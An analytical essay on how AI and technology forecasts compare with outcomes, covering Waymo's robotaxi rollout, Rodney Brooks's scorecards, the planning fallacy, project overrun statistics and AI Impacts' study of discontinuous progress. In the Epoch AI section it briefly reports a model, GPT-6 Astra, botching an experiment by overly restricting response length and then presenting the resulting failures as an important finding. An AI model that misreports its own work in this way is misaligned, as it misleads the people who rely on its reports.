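Waymo's paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 less than a year later, when it was operating in 10 markets (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). By November 2026 it served 13 areas by one count (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) and 15 metro areas by another (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In late October, Waymo (2026) announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory in a week.

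Even a company with a working product can set its dates too early. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) described the company as "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In June 2026 Waymo was still providing about 500,000 a week, so it needed to double its rides in six months. The previous doubling had taken almost a year.

Driverless freeway rides have gone worse. On November 12, 2025, Waymo became the first company in the US to offer them, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Insurance Journal, 2025, *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US*). It suspended them everywhere in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars handle construction zones (Tolomia, 2026, *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service*), and resumed them in July. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's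 driverless cars from the state's freeways after more cars had driven into work zones and one had tried to pass a police traffic break. The department called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in Potter). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them.

A milestone can be met and then undone. Anyone scoring the milestone "driverless freeway rides for the public" in December 2025 would have marked it as achieved, but a year later nobody in the US could take one with Waymo.

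### Brooks's scorecards

Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has scored them every year since. His misses run in both directions.

His most inaccurate forecast about driverless cars was too pessimistic. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years ahead of his date.

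Brooks doesn't concede the point entirely, because people still help the cars. He describes customer agents who take calls from passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open. This is a good objection to the economics, since the point of removing the driver was to save the driver's wages. But if remote help means that Waymo hasn't beaten Brooks's date, it hasn't met the executives' dates either, and Brooks applies this standard consistently. A reader who does count Waymo as driverless should count Brooks's forecast as eight years too pessimistic and use the smaller delay ratios for the executives.

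He was far too optimistic about electric cars. He said they would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and some readers called him a pessimist, but the share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, but he now says no city has considered this, except perhaps Singapore.

Another prediction was that fewer than 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. Brooks declared it correct in mid-2026, 18 months early, because he expected Waymo to end the year in 10 cities and couldn't see it growing fivefold in 2027. Waymo had reached 13 or 15 areas by November, so it would now have to grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 3.8 to prove him wrong, which is still very unlikely.

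A newer forecast has fared less well. In January 2026 he said that Tesla's planned taxi with no steering wheel was "years away from any realistic deployment". Tesla added such cars to its Austin fleet that September. He could still argue that this deployment isn't "realistic", since Tesla's taxis had driven only about 3.3 million miles without supervision by October, compared with Waymo's 200 million by June.

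Hardware is often deployed slowly, but not always. Brooks also did not foresee how quickly flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would increase. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times eight years later. He calls that growth, about 38% a year, very high for any complex technology.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought AI would be better than them within five years, though it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places that year and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Hinton has since admitted that he was wrong about the jobs, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026).

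Hinton combined two forecasts, that software would read scans better than people do and that hospitals would then stop needing radiologists. The second doesn't follow from the first, because radiologists also decide which scans to take, discuss results with other doctors and are responsible for the diagnosis. Software that makes each scan quicker to read may also lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton's forecast about jobs has a delay ratio of at least 2, based on his five-year date. That figure doesn't apply to his forecast about the software, which could match radiologists at reading images without reducing their numbers.

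### Why use lags behind ability

Rare events cause much of the delay. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Answering an occasional request is cheap, but answering a whole fleet at once is expensive. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem.

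Regulators also have reason to treat driving software more strictly than human drivers. The state can take away the license of a person who drives into a work zone, but when a Waymo does it, the rest of the fleet may make the same mistake because every car runs the same software. California therefore restricted the whole fleet.

Liability works in a similar way, because a company that replaces drivers takes on the blame for crashes. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city. One of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Brooks says Cruise was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service in late 2023 and closed it in December 2024.

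Taxi drivers also do work that people overlooked, such as shutting doors, cleaning and refueling the car, and talking to the police. Waymo has had to hire or arrange for other people to do these things, and it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. All of this takes time, even though none of it requires better AI.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI side of Tesla's self-driving work for five years, explained the delay in an October 2025 interview as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. In his experience, each further nine takes about as much effort as the last.

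With *n* nines, a system fails once in 10ⁿ attempts, and the total effort is about *n* times the effort of the first nine:

| Reliability | Fails once in | Effort so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 1 round |
| 99% | 100 | 2 rounds |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3 rounds |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 4 rounds |
| 99.999% | 100,000 | 5 rounds |

Suppose a team reaches 90% reliability in two years. The product already works in nearly every demonstration, so an observer might guess that it needs one more year. If it has to reach 99.999%, the remaining four rounds will take eight years at the same pace, a delay ratio of 8.

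The history of driverless cars roughly fits this pattern. In autumn 2015, a blind man rode alone through Austin in a Google car that had no steering wheel or pedals. The public had to wait another five years for driverless rides near Phoenix and about nine years for rides in San Francisco.

Karpathy's rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, and nobody has shown that it holds across AI. It also concerns effort rather than time. If a company doubles its spending, or better tools double what its engineers can do, later rounds could take half as long as early ones.

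Many uses of AI don't need five nines (99.999% reliability), because the reliability required depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. Suppose an AI saves an hour each time it succeeds, and an unnoticed failure wastes 1,000 hours. It breaks even only if it succeeds about 99.9% of the time (1,000 ÷ 1,001). If a person instead checks each result in ten minutes, catches every failure and redoes the failed tasks by hand, an AI that succeeds only 50% of the time still saves an average of 20 minutes per task (0.5 × 60 − 10).

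Programming is much closer to the second case, because a programmer can test new code and discard it if it fails. In January 2026, three months after the interview, Karpathy wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code by hand to leaving most of it to AI agents.

### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most developed argument for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion (the spread of those products through the economy), each of which moves at its own speed. They argue that diffusion can go no faster than people, organisations and laws can adapt, so a sudden improvement in AI's abilities need not cause a sudden change in how people use it. They expect diffusion to be slowest where mistakes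 are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came after they had redesigned the factory around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against reading too much into the number of people who have tried generative AI, because most of them used it for only a small part of their working time.

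Driverless cars and radiology support this argument. It is weaker for AI that people can use on computers they already own, without new vehicles or permits. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right that offices will reorganise slowly, but revenue and usage figures can show whether adoption has been slower than forecasters expected.

### Adoption that came early

So far, people have mostly put AI to use faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

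These figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Adoption was ahead of forecast but still small, since at 5.7% people were doing about nineteen tasks in twenty without AI. The revenue forecasts weren't all too low either, since Todd's own median for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of use, since a company can pay for an AI tool that its staff rarely use. It is still better evidence of use than a benchmark score, because customers who get nothing from a product eventually stop paying for it.

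Even Brooks, who thinks much of the excitement about AI is overdone, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress over the previous year. He called the field "high impact, but narrow" and attributed the assistants' success to the controls that companies had built around the models.

### Trying to automate an office

Epoch AI published a first attempt to test how much of its own work AI can do. Anson Ho, one of its researchers, gave AI agents some of his regular tasks. The agents failed all of them, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

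The organisation then built a larger test from tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI could take over 65% of the work. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the output for every task if an employee had submitted it. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the ones that mattered. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of responses so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who relied on that report would have been worse off than with no report.

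*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the results of the next round in November. It tested six models, including two newer ones, and none met the standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A model can therefore lead on benchmarks and still fail at real work, so forecasting benchmark scores isn't enough to predict when AI will be able to do a job.

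Epoch AI's method makes the failure look more complete than it was. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. If it removes tasks once AI can do them, the test will contain only tasks that AI still fails.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. AI still fails at more than four projects in five, but its success rate has risen sixfold, so a forecast that the rate would stay near 2.5% because real work is hard would have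 been badly wrong.

### Separate corrections for ability and use

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do need different corrections from forecasts of when it will be put to use. Brooks similarly says that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming the speeds are the same. The delays in driverless cars are a reason to postpone a forecast of when most taxis will be driverless, but not a forecast of when AI will prove a theorem.

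To forecast when AI will be put to use, it makes more sense to add a lag to the expected date of the first convincing demonstration than to multiply the whole forecast period. Permits, insurance and the final improvements in reliability mostly come after that demonstration, and they take roughly as long whether it was early or late. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 expects AI to demonstrate some dangerous physical job in 2030. Driverless taxis took five years to go from a ride without a driver to a public service in one area, which suggests about 2035. If the demonstration comes in 2028 instead, the same lag gives 2033. Doubling the original four-year forecast would give 2034 in both cases, ignoring the early demonstration.

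Five years is the lag for one technology in one country, so it is only a rough guide. Where a person can easily check the AI's work, as in programming, the lag may be a few months. It will be much longer for a service that has to work everywhere, such as driverless cars, but how much longer is not yet known. Whether to add a lag at all depends on what the forecaster was predicting, because someone who was asked when companies would replace their staff has probably included one already.

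## How late plans and technology forecasts usually run

The carmakers that promised self-driving taxis by 2021 were announcing plans for their own products, and there is strong evidence that people usually finish their own projects later than planned. But typical overruns are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts AI's founders made, and most AI forecasts are not project plans.

### The planning fallacy

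The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department. They distinguished information about the case at hand from information about how similar cases turned out. Planners mostly use the first kind. They imagine the steps of the project, and no single step looks likely to fail. But a building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. If ten such things must go right and each has an independent 90% chance, the chance that they all do is about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

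Kahneman and Tversky also thought that planners who add extra time for delays rarely add enough, because they start from the original date and stay too close to it. This is a reason to move forecast dates later even when forecasters have already allowed for delay.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students who were finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The students who submitted had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Four others had still not submitted two semesters later, and the averages leave them out, so the average delay for the whole group was longer. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", and fewer than half finished even by that date.

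The table compares average times across the studies, with the delay ratio calculated from the averages.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Delay ratio | Finished by predicted date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Academic tasks | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School projects | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
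| Computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

The students' predictions were biased but still informative. Those who expected to take longer on their thesis generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

Buehler and colleagues asked the students with school projects to think aloud while they predicted when they would finish. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work and only 7% concerned past experience. When students explained why they had missed earlier dates, they tended to blame temporary problems specific to those projects, which gave them little reason to expect a delay next time.

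In the experiment with the computer assignment, some students had to recall when they usually finished such work and describe how that experience might apply to the new task. This removed the bias towards early dates but didn't make the predictions more accurate, because the students now guessed too late as often as too early and their typical error was just as large. If they had assumed they would finish at their usual time, about a day before the deadline, they would have been far too pessimistic.

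### Outside observers

Buehler and colleagues then asked 123 other students to predict when people in that experiment would finish. Each student saw one person's deadline and predicted date, along with that person's plans, past record or both.

The people doing the assignment predicted it would take 5.5 days, and it took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days. The delay ratio was about 1.2 for the people doing the work and 0.8 for the observers, who overestimated the time. The observers' typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the work, although that difference could be due to chance.

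Anyone who moves another person's predicted date later is in the same position as the experiment's observers, who knew the date the person had given, suspected it was optimistic, and overcorrected. AI forecasts since 2021 show a similar pattern. Company leaders, who are doing the work, have named dates that were somewhat too early, while superforecasters and the public have underestimated progress. A computer assignment due within two weeks is only loosely analogous to AI research, but the experiment shows that the planning fallacy doesn't justify assuming that outsiders' forecasts are also too early.

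### Overruns by type of project

Famous delays exaggerate how late large projects run. The planners of the Sydney Opera House expected in 1957 to finish in 1963, but a scaled-down version opened in 1973, a delay ratio of about 2.7. Montreal's mayor promised in 1969 that the stadium for the 1976 Olympics would have a retractable roof. The roof was not in place until 1989, a ratio of 2.9.

Larger samples give lower figures. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2019), in the Canadian *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*, compared 274 hydroelectric dams with other kinds of construction. They counted time from the decision to build, so the dams' average schedule overrun of 42% is a delay ratio of 1.42.

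| Project type | Projects | Average delay ratio | Share late | Average cost overrun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 191 | 1.65 | 93% | 122% |
| Rail | 308 | 1.48 | 80% | 41% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 274 | 1.42 | 80% | 96% |
| Coal, gas and oil power | 124 | 1.36 | 76% | 31% |
| Bridges | 51 | 1.23 | 74% | 32% |
| Tunnels | 56 | 1.22 | 50% | 38% |
| Wind power | 53 | 1.22 | 64% | 13% |
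| Roads | 963 | 1.20 | 71% | 24% |
| Power transmission | 50 | 1.08 | 12% | 8% |
| Solar power | 39 | 1.00 | 22% | 1% |

Most kinds of project run late, but none of the averages comes near the ratios of 3 or 4 for the founders' forecasts of AI. A few very late projects also pull the averages up. Dams took 42% longer than planned on average, but the median dam took 27% longer. Solar projects finished on time on average, which fits Flyvbjerg and Budzier's view that projects do best when builders can work fast and repeat the same modules.

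Planners don't seem to have learned from these delays. Average overruns on dams have stayed the same for 60 years. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine in ten very large projects go over budget, with no improvement in 70 years of records.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that better data and models alone won't fix overruns, because the errors run so consistently in one direction. They blame optimism and politics. Promoters who need approval and contractors who want to win the bid have a reason to give low estimates, and the politicians who backed the plan have often left office before anyone can check it. Part of the typical overrun therefore comes from deliberately low estimates rather than mistakes about how long the work will take.

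A project can also meet its date by sacrificing something else, such as its budget. The organisers of the Olympic Games can't postpone the opening ceremony to save money, so problems lead to higher spending. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), the Games went over budget by an average of 159%, and none of the 23 Games in the comparison stayed within budget. Similarly, an AI company could release a model on the promised day by spending more or accepting a weaker model, so an on-time release would be weak evidence that it had estimated the work well.

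### Computing projects

Software is closer to AI than dams are, and the typical software project stays closer to its budget than software's reputation suggests. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Among the 4,677 with usable cost figures, the median project cost what its planners had expected. The average project cost 1.8 times the expected amount because a few ran far over budget. The worst overrun was on a project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

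About 40% of the projects went over budget, and 11% cost more than twice the estimate. The original paper gives the second figure as 26.5%, but *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that this is a percentage of only the projects that went over budget.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had schedules for 962 projects. They found that the delays fit a power law, in which extreme cases are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. For projects with a delay ratio above 1.08, their fitted curve implies that the chance of the ratio exceeding *x* is:

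(*x* ÷ 1.08)^−2.3

This gives about a 24% chance that such a project takes more than twice as long as planned, and a 5% chance that it takes more than four times as long. The curve also implies that the longer a project has overrun, the more further delay to expect. A project that has taken twice its planned time has even odds of reaching 2.7 times, and one that has taken four times its planned time has even odds of reaching 5.4 times. Late software projects therefore follow Hofstadter's law to some extent, although the sample is too small to show much about the most extreme delays.

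Cancelled projects are missing from the data because organisations rarely record how they ended. This censoring makes the record look better than it should. Even so, average delays in software are moderate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite three smaller studies that found average schedule overruns of 22% or 23%, and another study, of 106 projects at a single company, that found projects took twice as long as estimated on average. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, which used a different sample, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the sixth of projects with the worst cost overruns went over budget by 200% on average but over schedule by only about 70%.

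### Reference-class forecasting

Planners can correct for the planning fallacy with reference-class forecasting. They gather a sample of similar finished projects, work out how often overruns of each size occurred, and adjust the new estimate accordingly. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using at least 20 to 30 projects.

In one dataset of dam costs, for example, half of dams went over budget by 34% or less, and 80% went over by 104% or less. If engineers estimate that a new dam will cost $1 billion, a funder who accepts even odds of going over budget should set aside $1.34 billion, and one who wants to be 80% sure of having enough should set aside $2.04 billion. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found almost the same result, that a budget increase of 99% would leave a 20% risk of going over.

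This calculation adds an amount and a level of certainty to the claim that "it always takes longer." The right level of certainty depends on which error would do more harm. A dam's funders worry that it will be late and expensive, so they plan for long delays and high costs. Someone preparing for dangerous AI may worry more that it will arrive early, and would need to know the earliest plausible dates as well as the median.

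The overrun data also have to come from the same project stage as the forecast. Flyvbjerg and Budzier warn that planners often take overruns measured after contractors signed and apply them to estimates made years earlier, which makes the correction too small.

A planner's own list of risks is a poor substitute for past results. The company building the Niagara Tunnel in Canada allowed 36 weeks for delays in the tunnelling contract, which was meant to be enough with 90% certainty. The project finished 42 months late.

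Since 2003 the British Treasury has told officials to correct project estimates for optimism, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier say officials rarely apply the correction to schedules.

Kahneman and Tversky's original version differs from a simple delay. They would move a forecast towards the average of the reference class, and move it further when such forecasts have been less reliable. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books sell 4,000 on average, and the editor's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.6 with actual sales. The corrected forecast is:

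4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

If the editor had expected only 1,000 sales, the same formula would have raised the forecast to 2,200. It could also move an unusually late date forecast earlier, whereas the claim that AI always takes longer would only move forecasts later.

Kahneman and Tversky also found that people state ranges that are too narrow. When people were 98% sure that their range contained the answer, the answer typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time. This supports Armstrong and Sotala's advice to widen the range around any date for AI.

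### How old technology forecasts turned out

Forecasts of new technologies are a closer comparison for AI than construction schedules, but their accuracy is harder to measure.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list, which judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener expected 80 or more to come true.

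The grades depend partly on how generously the grader reads the wording. Andy Hines, who teaches forecasting at the University of Houston, went through the list himself and judged that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred and another 25% had come close.

Accuracy also varied by field. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but no more than about half were correct in any of the other eight fields, which included aerospace, health and transport. Albright attributes the difference to computing's sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which already existed in 1967 and which forecasters could follow. Simon and Minsky were also writing about computers in those years, but they had no measured trend in machine intelligence to follow.

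Forecast dates that were too early are much easier to detect from the list than dates that were too late. An innovation expected by 2000 that arrived in 1975 counts as an ordinary success, and one that Kahn and Wiener never thought of doesn't count at all. The panel's result therefore shows that Kahn and Wiener expected too much of the technologies they named, but not that they expected too much of technology as a whole.

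Other reviews describe errors in both directions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, citing underwater cities and commuting by helicopter, but adds that computers and wireless telephones did better than even some of their inventors expected. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), which covers five decades of American forecasts, also calls the record mixed. Some technologies disappointed, such as the systems that were supposed to integrate factories in the 1980s, while others far exceeded expectations.

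An average delay ratio from hundreds of such forecasts would be useful, but Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past exercises in forecasting at least ten years ahead. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, the information needed to check the others was often hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

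Muehlhauser found a few systematic studies. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, assessed military forecasts, and Fye and colleagues (2013) analysed a large collection of technology forecasts using a method he considered particularly transparent. He judged that these studies, like Albright's, had many of the same problems. An earlier Open Philanthropy review calls a related 2012 analysis by Mullins the most exhaustive the reviewer had seen, and treats Mullins's findings as another reason to expect experts to be poor at forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though poor forecasts can be too late as well as too early.

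### Whether the record applies to AI

Kahneman and Tversky themselves doubted that every forecast has a useful reference class. They described predicting when an effective cure for leukaemia would be found as an "essentially unique" problem, with little or no relevant record of similar cases. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive is much more like that than like predicting when a student will finish a thesis.

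A defender of the heuristic could reply with another of their suggestions, that projects with little in common can still be compared by the percentage by which each exceeded its estimate. This works well for a company developing a product, because the company has a starting point, a goal and an estimate. It works less well for a survey respondent who names a year for HLMI, because the respondent isn't managing the work and no one has made a "decision to build" HLMI from which to measure an overrun.

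Another difference is that many AI milestones need only one team to succeed, whereas everything has to go right for a building to finish on time. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of solving a famous problem by a given date, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, even though someone who studied any one team would expect it to fail. In practice the teams aren't independent, since they use similar methods and may all be missing the same idea, so the true chance would be lower.

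AI could meet the survey milestone about a famous mathematics problem by solving any one of several problems. HLMI is more like the building, because it requires success at every task, so the hardest task determines the date. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation for delay therefore applies more strongly to forecasts of HLMI than to forecasts of the first success at something.

A student has a fixed number of hours in a day, but investors can multiply the money and computing power available to a whole field. Suppose forecasters expect a milestone to need 100 units of research, and the field does 10 units a year. The milestone would take 10 years at a constant pace, or about 4.3 years if the pace grows smoothly and doubles every two years. If it really needs 200 units, it would take 20 years at the constant pace, a delay ratio of 2. At the growing pace it would take about 6 years, a ratio of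 about 1.4.

A forecast that assumes growth can also run late if the growth stops. A forecaster who predicted 4.3 years because they expected the pace to increase would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if it stayed constant. Extra money may also do little for a milestone that depends on a new insight. Underestimating the work by half doesn't always double the time, although it would for a student working alone.

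The promoters of a railway may need an early date to get approval, and the head of an AI company may need one to attract investors. A researcher who answers an anonymous survey has no such need. The researcher may still be too optimistic, but salesmanship, which causes part of the typical overrun, shouldn't affect the forecast.

### AI forecasts that are plans

A company's release date for its next model is an ordinary plan. The company is estimating its own work, has a fairly clear goal and benefits from sounding confident. The same is true of the opening date of a data centre, or Waymo's aim of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It makes sense to expect later dates than the ones announced. With the average delay ratios for software, about 1.2 to 2, a release promised in 10 months would take 12 to 20. Todd estimates that what company leaders forecast in six months took six to 18,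 which overlaps with the software range but includes longer delays.

The executives' forecasts for driverless cars were plans that also depended on unsolved research. For a car that drives itself everywhere, the forecasts' delay ratios are already between 2 and 3.7, higher than the average for any type of construction in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data. A correction based on data from finished projects would have been too small, because such data leaves out projects whose builders never found a way to finish them.

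Forecasts of benchmark scores and survey dates for HLMI are not plans, but adjusting them for typical construction delays would make a moderate difference. The 2023 survey put HLMI 24 years away, in 2047. Multiplying those 24 years by 1.27, the ratio for the median dam, moves the date to about 2053, and multiplying by 1.65, the average for nuclear power, moves it to about 2063. When Levermore applied a similar factor of 1.5 to AI researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks, the forecasts became less accurate.

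## Whether technology advances in small steps

Even if AI forecasts have little in common with building schedules, a sceptic can argue for later dates on the grounds that technology in general advances in small steps. If so, a forecast of dramatic change within a few years is probably too early.

People who call progress incremental may mean that it has no large jumps, that each year adds about the same amount, or that it is slow. These are separate claims. Suppose a machine's performance starts at 100. After ten years it reaches 200 if it gains 10 points a year, but about 5,800 if it gains 50% a year, even though it never departs from its trend.

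The land speed record, covered in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), is a real example. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year until around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, when it began to rise by 164 miles per hour each year. Yet the new records came so close together that none was more than ten years ahead of a straight-line trend across the whole history.

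A technology can also advance in jumps and still progress slowly overall. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that people took seven thousand years to go from building structures five metres tall to thirteen metres. Egyptian builders then reached 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

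A discontinuity is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate. To learn how common discontinuities are, AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have had one. It asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty, and searched for abrupt-looking graphs, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. It then looked for measures with usable data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridge spans and deaths from syphilis.

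They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

AI Impacts counted every jump of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years "large". Many historical records are patchy, so a point can lie far from the best-guess line without being very surprising. A researcher therefore judged which jumps clearly broke with an established trend, and AI Impacts called those "robust".

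Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 12 (32%) had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Date | Measure | Years of progress at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Size of ships | about 400 |
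| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | more than 100 |
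| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

These jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, so most progress came in smaller steps. The average trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% over a decade.

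### How far to trust the base rate

The 32% figure is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It calls the figure a loose upper bound. The researchers also studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the figure too low, but this error is smaller.

The jumps were also concentrated in measures that few people would use to summarize progress. Of the 88 jumps of more than ten years, 73 were in 16 trends that each tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six other trends came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none of those had a large jump. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and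 lost money on it for years. An AI system could likewise make a large jump on one benchmark without becoming much more useful.

Counting in years also hides jumps in fast-moving fields. A sudden tenfold improvement equals 116 years of progress in a technology that improves by 2% a year. In a technology that doubles every year, it equals only 3.3 years, and AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity.

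AI Impacts has measured only two AI trends in this way, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. One was the error rate in ImageNet, an image-labelling contest. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend was based on just two years of earlier results. The evidence from chess is better because the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings of the best program cover 1984 to 2018. The ratings rose so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates that jump to 2007 and estimates that it equalled a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate.

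Two trends are too few to give a base rate for AI. If AI does advance without jumps, that would be a reason to doubt forecasts that depend on a jump, but not forecasts that continue the existing trend. Jumps bring milestones forward, so a forecaster who ignores them will tend to give dates that are slightly too late.

The investigation can't show how often progress falls behind its trend, because AI Impacts searched only for advances that came early. If a field stalled for a century and then caught up all at once, AI Impacts would record no discontinuity.

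Jumps may also help predict the pace of later progress. Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the 1987 discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the pyramids are an obvious counterexample. But if the pattern is real, AI progress may not soon return to its old pace after a jump.

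### How steady progress can arrive suddenly

Some of the jumps came from technologies that had been improving steadily before they could affect the record. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour in 1903, roughly the speed that the fastest ocean liners would average in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But early planes could fly only a few hundred feet, so their growing speed made no difference to the transatlantic record until 1919, when a plane with enough range crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

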